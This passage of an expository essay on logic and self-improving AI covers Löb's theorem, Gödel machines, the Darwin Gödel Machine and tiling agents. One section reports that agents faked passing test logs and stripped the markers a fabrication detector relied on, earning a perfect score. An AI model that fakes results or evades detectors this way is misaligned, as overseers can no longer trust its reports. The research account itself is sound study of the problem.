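- (b) The system proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- (c) The system proves □p → □□p.

It also needs a sentence s, made by the same trick as D, for which the system proves s ↔ (□s → p). In words, s states that if s is provable, then p. Suppose that the system proves □p → p. It can then prove each of the following lines:

1. s → (□s → p), which is half of the definition of s.
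2. □(s → (□s → p)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □s → □(□s → p), from line 2 by (b).
4. □s → (□□s → □p), from line 3 by (b).
5. □s → □□s, by (c).
6. □s → □p, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □s → p, from line 6 and the supposition □p → p.
8. s, from line 7 and the other half of the definition.
9. □s, from line 8 by (a).
10. p, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second theorem is the case where p is 0 = 1. The system is consistent if 0 = 1 is not provable, which is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If the system proves this formula, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

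A sound system proves only truths, so every sentence of the form □p → p is true of it. Löb's theorem shows that the system can prove such a sentence only when it can already prove p. The missing sentences can be added as axioms, but they describe only the original system. If we add "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" to a sound system S, the resulting system S+ proves that S is consistent but not that S+ is. Perlis described this in terms of a reasoner, which gains an accurate picture only of its earlier self when it adopts such a belief.

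### A visitor to the island of knights and knaves

Raymond Smullyan, a logician and writer of puzzles, showed that these theorems apply to believers as well as to formal systems. In *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (1986), from the Monterey conference, he reads □p as "the reasoner believes p". Condition (a) means that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. By (b) and (c), she also believes that she draws the consequences of her beliefs and that she is aware of each belief she holds. Smullyan calls her a reasoner of type 4.

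Imagine an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A type 4 reasoner visits, believing these rules. She also trusts herself about treasure: she believes that if she ever believes there is gold on the island, there is gold. A native tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then there is gold on this island." She reasons as follows:

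1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said. I will also believe that I believe him to be a knight, so I will believe that there is gold.
2. If I believe there is gold, there is gold. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, there is gold.
3. That is exactly what he said. He told the truth, so he is a knight.
4. Now I believe that he is a knight, so there is gold.

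There may be no gold, in which case the native is a knave and the visitor was wrong to trust herself. But anyone who reasons this way and has that trust must come to believe there is gold, without any evidence about it. The native's remark corresponds to the sentence s in Löb's proof. A system with arithmetic can construct the remark itself, without a native.

Smullyan calls a reasoner *modest* if she believes "if I believe p, then p" only when she already believes p. By Löb's theorem, a type 4 reasoner is modest if she can form the necessary self-referential sentences. Such a reasoner therefore becomes inconsistent if she believes in her own consistency.

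### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

Suppose the native says instead, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the visitor comes to believe that he is a knight, she will notice that she believes it and conclude that he lied, which makes her inconsistent. If she comes to believe that he is a knave, she will conclude that his statement is false and that she does, or will, believe he is a knight. Smullyan calls a reasoner *stable* if she believes p whenever she believes that she believes p, so a stable visitor would then believe both that he is a knave and that he is a knight. A consistent and stable visitor can therefore never decide which he is, which explains the title of Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided*. An onlooker who knows that she is consistent can conclude that the native is a knight.

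The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas based an argument against mechanism on this difference in 1961. For any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, Gödel's method gives a true sentence that the machine cannot prove. Lucas argued that a person can see that the sentence is true, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind. He also thought that a person can properly assert their own consistency, while a machine cannot prove its own. He allowed that a machine could be made to examine its own performance, but argued that taking the findings into account would turn it into a different machine, the old one with a part added.

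Hilary Putnam had already objected to arguments of this kind. A person can prove that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but so can the machine. To go further, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, which may be very hard to establish for a complicated machine. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument leaves open the possibility that a person is a machine but cannot discover which one. C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone but Lucas can consistently assert it, but this does not show that everyone else has a superior kind of mind.

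Smullyan's version makes the weakness easier to see because its derivation never assumes that the reasoner is a machine. A person whose beliefs meet the conditions cannot consistently believe in their own consistency either. If a person's beliefs do not meet the conditions, perhaps because people overlook consequences and contradict themselves, comparing that person with an ideally consistent machine is unfair. Lucas answered that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, since they give up a belief when they notice a contradiction. Programs can do this too, as Doyle's truth maintenance system did in the 1970s.

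Lucas was right that a machine which adds its own consistency as an axiom becomes a different formal system, but this does not show that a machine cannot add it. A person's beliefs also change when they learn something, and we still call them the same person.

### Reasoning from what one does not believe

Löb's theorem concerns what follows when a reasoner trusts its beliefs. Robert Moore, an AI researcher at SRI International in California, studied what a reasoner can conclude from lacking a belief. For example, he was certain that he had no elder brother, though he had never been given a proof, because he would surely know if he had an elder brother. In 1985 he published *autoepistemic logic*, a theory of an ideal agent that reasons in this way about its own beliefs.

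Moore treated belief as an operator, so again let □p mean "I believe p". Let A be the set of premises that the agent starts with, and let T be a candidate for everything it ends up believing. T is a *stable expansion* of A if T consists of exactly the logical consequences of the following, taken together:

- the premises in A,
- □p for every p that is in T,
- ¬□p for every p that is not in T.

The definition is deliberately circular. We guess a complete set of beliefs, add to the premises a correct report of what is and is not in that set, and check whether the same set follows from the two together. The logic treats □p as a simple statement about the agent, so p does not follow from □p alone.

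In Moore's example, the only premise is "if I have an elder brother, I believe that I do". If T does not contain "I have an elder brother", the report includes "I do not believe that I have an elder brother". Together with the premise, this implies that I have none, and T passes the check. If T does contain "I have an elder brother", it fails, because the premise and the report do not imply that sentence. So there is one stable expansion, in which the agent believes that it has no elder brother. Adding the premise "I have an elder brother" removes this conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new premise never removes a conclusion.

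Some premises have no stable expansion, so they leave the agent with no stable set of beliefs. One example is "if I do not believe p, then p", or ¬□p → p. If p is not in T, the report contains ¬□p, and the premise then yields p, so p should have been in T. If p is in T, the report contains □p, and the premise has no effect. Nothing else supports p, so it should not have been in T.

The reverse premise, "if I believe p, then p", or □p → p, allows two sets that pass. If p is not in T, the report contains ¬□p, nothing implies p, and T passes. If p is in T, the report contains □p, the premise yields p, and T also passes. In the second case the agent believes p only because it believes p. Kurt Konolige and others later proposed stricter definitions to exclude such self-supporting beliefs.

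The visitor to the island held this same premise about gold, and she had no choice but to believe there was gold. She had also heard the native's remark, which Moore's agent has not. If we add that remark as the premise "s if and only if (if I believe s, then p)", a set without p can no longer be an expansion. If such a set also lacks s, the agent does not believe s, which makes the right-hand side true, so s follows. If the set contains s, then s is equivalent to p, and nothing supports either of them. Only the expansion that contains p remains, in agreement with Löb's theorem.

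Moore's agent has perfect introspection, meaning that it knows, for every sentence, whether it believes that sentence. This is possible only because its language allows limited self-reference. After a conversation with Weyhrauch in 1986, Perlis proved that a reasoner with perfect introspection and a fully self-referential language must be inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence b equivalent to "I do not believe b". If the reasoner believes b, it also believes that it believes b, which contradicts b. If it does not believe b, it knows this, concludes b, and so believes b after all.

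### Logics designed to avoid Löb's theorem

Many of the usual logics of knowledge and belief include *positive introspection*, the principle that someone who believes p also believes that they believe p. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, pointed out that this is condition (c) of Löb's theorem. The standard logic of belief also includes the principle that the agent's beliefs are consistent, and the agent believes this principle because it believes every theorem of the logic. If its language includes Löb's sentence s, it therefore believes a contradiction, as Gödel's second theorem implies.

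Ahrenbach thinks that a logic for humanlike agents has to include such sentences. He notes that game theorists already use a self-referential notion, common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. This example is not enough to support his claim, because the definition does not put the self-reference inside a negation or the "if" part of a conditional, as s does, and the standard logics remain consistent when common knowledge is added. His better argument is that people can understand and reason about sentences like s.

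Ahrenbach proposes two logics that have separate operators for knowledge and belief. In both, whatever the agent knows is true, it believes everything it knows, and its beliefs are consistent. Neither includes positive introspection. He also leaves out *negative introspection*, the principle that someone who does not believe p believes that they do not, because it would imply positive introspection when combined with his other axioms. In its place, one logic requires that an agent who believes p does not believe that it fails to know p. The other requires only that such an agent does not *know* that it fails to know p.

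In exchange, these agents lose some awareness of their own minds. An agent can believe that the door is locked without believing that it believes this. Ahrenbach regards this as realistic for people, and it may be. The loss is more serious for a machine meant to examine its own reasoning, because the machine may fail to notice some of its own beliefs.

Giving up positive introspection also does not achieve consistency for knowledge. Montague's argument uses only the principle that what is known is true and the rule that every theorem is known, and Ahrenbach's two logics keep both. If their language contains a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", they are inconsistent, even though the usual derivation of Löb's theorem fails in them. Ahrenbach's soundness proofs do not conflict with this, because the models in them contain no such sentence. To allow it, he would have to restrict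 the principle or the rule, as des Rivières and Levesque did.

### Reasoners that only believe

By the end of the 1980s, logicians had proved theorems about which combinations of self-reference, introspection and self-trust are consistent. In nearly all of this work, the reasoner is a fixed set of beliefs closed under fixed rules. Perlis complained that the standard theories contain "no processes, no mistakes, no guesses, no decisions, no plans, no goals". He intended his DYNA to tolerate new beliefs, but it does not describe an agent acquiring them.

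Moore and Konolige wrote logics that connect knowledge with action, including what an agent must know before it can carry out a plan. An agent in these logics can open a safe if it knows the combination, but it cannot replace its own axioms or build another reasoner. An agent that could do so would have to decide whether to rely on conclusions that its replacement had not yet drawn. If the replacement reasons from the same axioms, Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving in general that its conclusions will be true, which later researchers named the Löbian obstacle. Smullyan's visitor does not face this problem, because her beliefs about the gold do not lead her to do anything.

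## Programs that change themselves only after a proof or a test

Smullyan's visitor and Moore's agent draw conclusions about their own beliefs, but these conclusions never change how they reason. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that can act on its conclusions by rewriting any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Minsky had required a self-improving program to recognise an improvement when it found one, and Schmidhuber's program does this by proof.

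### How a Gödel machine decides to change

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One, the *solver*, works on the machine's task by any ordinary method. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for a rewrite of either program or both, together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

The searcher reasons from axioms that a programmer supplies at the start. Besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, they cover four subjects:

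- The hardware: how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one time step to the next.
- The software: the exact initial contents of that memory, including the searcher and the axioms. This involves no circularity, for the same reason that a program can print its own text.
- The environment: whatever the programmer knows about how the world responds to the machine's outputs. This may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions.
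- The utility function: which inputs count as reward, what each operation costs, and how to combine them. In the standard case, utility is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life.

The searcher tries *proof techniques*, which are short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has read from its own memory. A bad technique therefore wastes time but cannot write an invalid proof.

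A checking instruction compares the last line of the proof with a fixed pattern, the *target theorem*. In simplified notation, for some time t in the near future, it is

U(switch at t) > U(do not switch at t).

Here U is the utility function, and "switch" means handing control to the rewrite that the technique has prepared. The time t lies in the future because checking takes time. If the last line fits the pattern and t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and then runs the rewrite, which is the only way it can change its code.

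If the machine does not switch at t, it keeps both its present solver and its searcher, which may find a better rewrite later. U on the right-hand side therefore includes any reward that the later rewrite would bring.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a Gödel machine has 1,000 steps left to run and its solver earns 1 point per step. The searcher finds a rewrite, A, that takes 10 steps to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and then raises the solver's rate to 2 points per step. Further search would find only one other useful rewrite, B, which also takes 10 steps to install but raises the rate to 3 points per step. Whether the machine should switch to A depends on how long it would take to find B and on whether A keeps the searcher.

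| Choice | B is 200 steps of search away | B is 600 steps of search away |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching | 2,570 | 1,770 |
| Switch to an A that deletes the searcher | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Switch to an A that keeps the searcher | 2,740 | 2,340 |

In the first column, waiting earns 200 points from the old solver and then 790 × 3 from B, or 2,570 in all. An A that deletes the searcher earns only 990 × 2, or 1,980, so if the axioms are true, the machine cannot prove the target theorem for it. An A that keeps the searcher earns 2 points per step during the search for B, so it is better than waiting. In the second column, B takes so long to find that even an A without a searcher is better than waiting. If the machine finds that version first, it will install that version and never reach B.

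The machine can justify switching to the A that keeps the searcher by proving that B is more than 30 steps of search away, without calculating these totals. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that this gain outweighs the brief time needed to install the rewrite, whatever the exact utilities are.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

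Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes that the utility function can be stated formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, any rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem is "globally optimal", which he defines as having higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short. The option of not switching includes waiting for any rewrite the searcher would find later, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that it is better than waiting.

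This optimality is narrower than the name suggests. In the second column of the example, the version of A without a searcher satisfies the theorem, although B earns 50% more per step. A machine with a slow searcher can end up with a mediocre program and still satisfy the theorem.

Consistency is also too weak to support conclusions about real rewards, so the guarantee requires sound axioms. For example, an axiom might state that pressing a lever earns 5 points when it actually earns nothing. The axioms could still be consistent, and the machine could prove that it should press the lever for the rest of its life.

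The theorem also removes the need for Good's hierarchy, in which each type of learning improves the one below it. The Gödel machine needs only one kind of theorem, because U covers all the points it earns until the end of its life. U therefore includes both the later gains from a rewrite that makes the machine better at finding rewrites and the later losses from one that earns well for 100 steps and then ruins the searcher. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the meta-levels into one. He treats the collapse as settled, though Löb's theorem makes it hard for a machine to prove such things about a searcher that replaces its own.

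### Three objections

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some rewrites may be useful even though the machine can never prove that they are. Schmidhuber accepts this and says that the machine will ignore them. He adds that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often adopt a change because it did well in tests, without a proof, and a machine that insists on proof gives up such gains. He has a stronger reply to Rice's theorem, which is that a machine with a limited life, like the chess program, deals with a limited number of events.

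In practice, the time needed to find proofs is a more serious problem. The searcher gives each proof technique a share of its time equal to the technique's probability, which shrinks with length. If the language has ten instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, so the searcher needs about 10²⁰ steps to give that technique one step. At a billion steps per second, this takes more than 3,000 years. Schmidhuber proved that the search time is at most a constant multiple of the fastest technique's own running time, but here the constant is 10²⁰.

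Schmidhuber replies that the machine can improve its searcher, that people also find some proofs hard, and that important proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, already rely heavily on computers. But the original searcher still has to find the first improvement. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems a programmer should add as axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

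Some target theorems have short proofs. In one of his examples, the solver begins with an enormous set-up phase, although the machine could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. With simple enough axioms, the machine can quickly prove that it should stop the set-up and press the lever. But whoever wrote the axioms had already specified what the lever does, which is most of the discovery.

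Errors in the axioms are the third problem. Schmidhuber argues that formal proof can work in an uncertain world because the axioms can include probabilities. He also grants that real hardware makes mistakes, so a realistic machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability. This covers uncertainties that the programmer has thought of, but it does not protect a machine whose axioms give a sensor failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is one in a hundred. The utility function has a similar weakness. The machine can replace it only with one that is better by the old one's standard. This prevents the machine from simply assigning itself imaginary rewards, but it also tends to preserve the programmer's omissions.

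### How far the implementations got

Building such a machine requires a program that can inspect and change itself while it runs, and a prover that can reason about that program. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber addressed this practical problem in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and in a second paper in 2012. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, counts this work among the early attempts to narrow the gap between ideal models and practical systems.

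Bas Steunebrink described the state of the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an October 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. He said that the problem of letting a system inspect itself at any time "can be considered solved". His solution was Sleight, a system for running programs written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Sleight divides a program's work into tiny blocks and can be interrupted between any two of them, which gives about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer. At each opportunity, a program can read and change its code, its variables and the record of what it is in the middle of doing.

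Sleight offers the kind of access that Smith wanted for 3-Lisp, but it uses a single interpreter and a stack of saved states instead of a tower of interpreters. Friedman and Wand had used this technique in Brown. Steunebrink called Sleight's design a "reflective bungalow". A program can easily cripple itself in Sleight, but it cannot crash the underlying system.

The part that would make it a Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". Steunebrink was encoding a description of how the system runs, so that a prover inside the system could reason about it. Provers normally assume that what they reason about does not change, but this one would have to reason about a running program that contained the prover itself. He did not know how well existing provers would handle this, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible further obstacle. He doubted that anyone could just start a Gödel machine and wait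 for results. He was also working on a second, quite different design for a system that grows from a small initial program.

### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

The Gödel machine rejects every change that it cannot prove useful, even if the change would be an improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether some other automatic gate could avoid this problem. Their gate is a program that receives the current program p and a candidate q, and always halts with "accept" or "reject". They call a gate *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. They proved that no gate is both sound and complete.

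The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any gate there is a program q that has access to its own text and does the following:

```
q:  run the gate on p and q
    if the gate accepts q:  output 0
    if the gate rejects q:  output 1
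```

The gate always halts, so q does too. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the gate was wrong to accept it. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as one program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by consulting it. They also show that no program that always halts can perform the easier task of examining a list of proposals and returning some improvement whenever the list contains one, even if the program has the code that generates the list.

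Randomizing the gate does not help if it must still be right with probability at least two-thirds on every pair. Hiding the gate's code prevents a proposer from constructing q, but q still exists, so the guarantee is still false. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

The argument also does not refute the Gödel machine, which was never claimed to accept every improvement. A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but no gate can be both sound and complete. A sound gate has to reject q, which then outputs 1, so the gate misses an improvement but accepts nothing bad.

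Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, a gate that requires proof rejects infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the pairs p and q for which a given formal system proves that q is better. No program can list all the pairs for which q is in fact better, because that would require recognising every p that never outputs 1, including those that run forever. If the formal system missed only finitely many pairs, we could add them by hand to complete the list, which is impossible. This result depends on programs that may run without limit. For a machine with a fixed lifespan in a fully known environment, a large enough computer could in principle compare two programs by running both to the end, so such a machine would miss improvements mainly because of weak axioms and lack of time.

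### Tests with a time limit

Practical gates run a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time. Moser and colleagues show that these limits restore both guarantees for a bounded score, which counts only answers that arrive within T steps. The gate runs every candidate for T steps and picks one that scores higher than p. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the gate's procedure, which takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

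The bounded score may still differ from the one that matters. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Program | Right within the limit | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
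| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The test detects only the first change because it already counted slow answers as failures, so the loss goes unnoticed even though no program is designed to deceive the test. The example assumes that slow answers are worth as much as fast ones. For a user who needs an answer within T steps, p₃ is the best of the four programs. For other users, Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer time limit, which would reveal the slow answers that had become wrong.

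### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025 Zhang, Hu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI built a system that relies on such tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, they called the original Gödel machine theoretical and argued that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool may help one language model and confuse another.

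Their system improves *coding agents*. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which gives the model its instructions and its tools for reading, editing and running code. The model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the surrounding program. The system keeps an archive that initially contains one simple agent, and it repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
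2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it is among the best so far.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in published software, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added tools for viewing a few lines of a file and replacing a piece of text, whereas the first agent could only handle whole files. They had also begun to make several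 attempts at a task and choose the best.

The Polyglot scores also show a risk of choosing agents by their test scores. When a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, some of that score is usually luck. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that the system used during its search, but 30.7 per cent on the full set. The first agent scored about the same on both.

Two comparisons tested whether the design mattered. In one, the first agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. This is evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, as recursive self-improvement requires. In the other, the system kept only its latest working agent, and a bad change then held back all later agents, a problem the archive avoided. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule requiring a higher score at every step would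 have eliminated that line. An archive may not be essential, though. *Self-Improving Coding Agent*, a similar system without this kind of open-ended search, went from 17 to 53 per cent on another sample of SWE-bench tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

Some of the gains carried over to a different model and a different benchmark. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, a much smaller gain over the first agent's 20.0 per cent.

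The agents could not change the language model, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a single unchanging program with the same resources could therefore simulate the whole process, including every rewrite. The same is true of the original Gödel machine when its resources are fixed. Self-modification can make a system faster or more useful, but it does not let the system decide questions that no fixed program with the same resources can decide.

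### False successes and a flawed benchmark

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that in some runs an agent skipped the tests of its code and instead produced a false log in which they had passed. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent went on as if its code had passed.

The researchers then asked the system to reduce such fabrications and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's output. Many of the changes did so, but others removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to, and one of these earned a perfect score. The researchers discovered this because the archive keeps every change for people to read. A heuristic in EURISKO had exploited that program's scoring in much the same way, by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

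SWE-bench itself has faults. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had filtered so that every task would be solvable. They added Polyglot partly because they thought language models had probably seen the benchmark in training. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that it no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

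These faults do not account for the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same kind of test. But the faults make it less clear what improved. A new workflow might help a model solve unfamiliar problems, or it might help the model recall a solution from training or satisfy a badly written test. An agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

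### Later versions

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, changes how the system chooses which agent to modify. It rates each agent by the results of its whole line of descent, because an agent that scores well may have poor descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem from that work: under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could do whatever a Gödel machine does. The resemblance makes sense because Schmidhuber's utility function also credits a rewrite with the later rewrites it makes possible. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate the measure from the descendants it has already produced and tested.

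Scores have continued to rise. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists 56.7 per cent (34 tasks) for Wang and colleagues and 78.3 per cent (47 tasks) for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues. The systems used different language models, so the difference is weak evidence of which method of self-improvement is better. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the series with a method based on comparing agents. Another recent system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after a test hidden from the agent. Moser and colleagues' argument implies that hiding the test makes it harder to exploit but not infallible.

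*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses a limit of the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn an agent's test logs into instructions for the next change. That design assumes that an agent that is good at its task is also good at improving agents, which is plausible when the task is programming but much less so for other tasks. In the new version, an agent can rewrite both the part that does the task and the procedure that proposes and applies changes. Testing only the task may then miss a harmful change to that procedure, because the damage may first appear in agents produced later.

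## Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A self-modifying program can rule out delayed damage of this kind only if it has grounds to trust its successor's future decisions. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem for agents that act only on proof. They call an agent *tiling* if it approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. Agents built on the most straightforward formal design do not tile.

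### The line that the agent cannot prove

In this example, an agent controls the gates of a reservoir above a town. It reasons in a formal system T, and in this section □p means "p is provable in T". The agent takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of Safe(b), the statement that b will not flood the town. If it finds no proof, it leaves the gates as they are, which we assume is safe.

The agent now wants to build a faster successor with the same rule and the same T. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that it is safe. The obvious proof goes like this:

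1. The successor floods the town only if it takes some action b that is not safe.
2. Its code lets it take b only after it finds a proof of Safe(b) in T.
3. So if it takes b, then □Safe(b).
4. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
5. So if it takes b, then Safe(b).
6. So it never floods the town, and building it is safe.

T can prove the first three lines from facts about the reservoir and the successor's code. Line 4 states that if T proves Safe(b), then b is safe, and the agent needs this for every action b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 4 for a particular b only if it also proves Safe(b). For example, T could prove line 4 for opening every gate during a storm only if it also proved that doing so is safe. So either T cannot prove line 4 for every action, or it proves that a dangerous action is safe, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

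The agent does not face this difficulty with its own actions. When it finds a proof of Safe(b), it has established Safe(b) and can act. It needs to infer that a statement is true from the existence of a proof only when it has not seen the proof.

Fallenstein and Soares show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that a less demanding rule runs into the same obstacle. Their agent has a default action and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion if the component also proves that the alternative is at least as good as the default. Suppose the agent can prove that its successor's default is at least as good as its own. The successor will depart from that default only with a proof that the alternative is at least as good, so the agent should be able to approve the successor easily. But the agent still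 has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If T could prove this in general, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst choice available.

### Approval without prediction

The agent would not need line 4 if it could predict each of the successor's actions and prove each one safe. But if the reservoir has twelve sensors with ten possible readings each, the successor may face a trillion different situations, and the first agent would have to solve them all in advance. It would then gain little by building the successor.

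Similarly, people who write a strong chess program expect it to win but cannot say which moves it will play, so their confidence has to come from how it chooses moves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use the term Vingean Principle for the requirement that a theory of trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. In a 2015 report, Fallenstein and Soares gave the name *Vingean reflection* to abstract reasoning about a successor whose actions cannot be predicted. Both terms refer to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee in detail what a mind smarter than their own would do.

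### Trust that runs down

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds, for every statement p, the axiom "if T₀ proves p, then p". T₂ adds the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove line 4 for a successor that uses T₆, because Löb's theorem applies only to what a system proves about its own proofs. That successor can approve an agent that uses T₅, but not another that uses T₆.

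| Agent | System it uses | Strongest system it can approve | Rewrites left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T₇ | T₆ | 7 |
| Second | T₆ | T₅ | 6 |
| Seventh | T₁ | T₀ | 1 |
| Eighth | T₀ | none | 0 |

The agent could start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ instead. But in Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged is also a choice of successor, so each decision uses up a level. An agent that makes a decision every millisecond would use up a million levels in less than 17 minutes. Its designers could pick a number so large that the agent would never run out of levels in practice, since larger numbers are hardly any harder to write down. The more serious problem is that no agent can approve an equal. An agent that uses T₇ could not rely on another agent that also uses T₇, even if the same people had built both and trusted them equally.

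Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered a single system in which the symbol κ stands for an unspecified number of remaining steps, so the system's text can stay the same from one generation to the next. But the trust still decreases, because the first agent can conclude only that what its successor proves for κ steps holds for κ − 1.

### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusted its successors completely might never act. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and it waits if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. If it also trusts whatever its later versions prove, it might put off pressing the button forever.

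- **Monday.** The agent reasons that if it waits, it will have the same code on Tuesday. It will then either press the button or wait, and it will wait only if it has a proof that the button will still get pressed. What it proves is true. So the button gets pressed either way, and the agent waits.
- **Tuesday.** The agent is in exactly the same situation, repeats the argument and waits.
- **Wednesday and after.** The same thing happens every day, so nobody ever presses the button.

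This is the *procrastination paradox*. Each day's argument relies on the next day's, and none relies on the button actually being pressed. A deadline would prevent this. If the button stopped working after Friday, the agent could not justify waiting past Friday, so it would press the button that day, and its earlier versions would have been right to trust it.

An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory (ZFC) presses the button on Monday because it cannot prove that waiting is harmless. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the procrastination paradox in ZFC. An agent that starts with T₇ waits seven days, reaches T₀ on the eighth and presses the button. The obstacle and the paradox are opposite failures, so a design that removes one may introduce the other.

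Benja Fallenstein found a construction that partly avoids both problems. It is an infinite series of sound systems in which each can trust the next, so the agent never runs out of rewrites. The trust covers only statements of the form "at every time t, such-and-such is the case", where a computation can check each instance, such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". "The button gets pressed at some time" does not have this form, so the agent cannot use the series to justify waiting forever.

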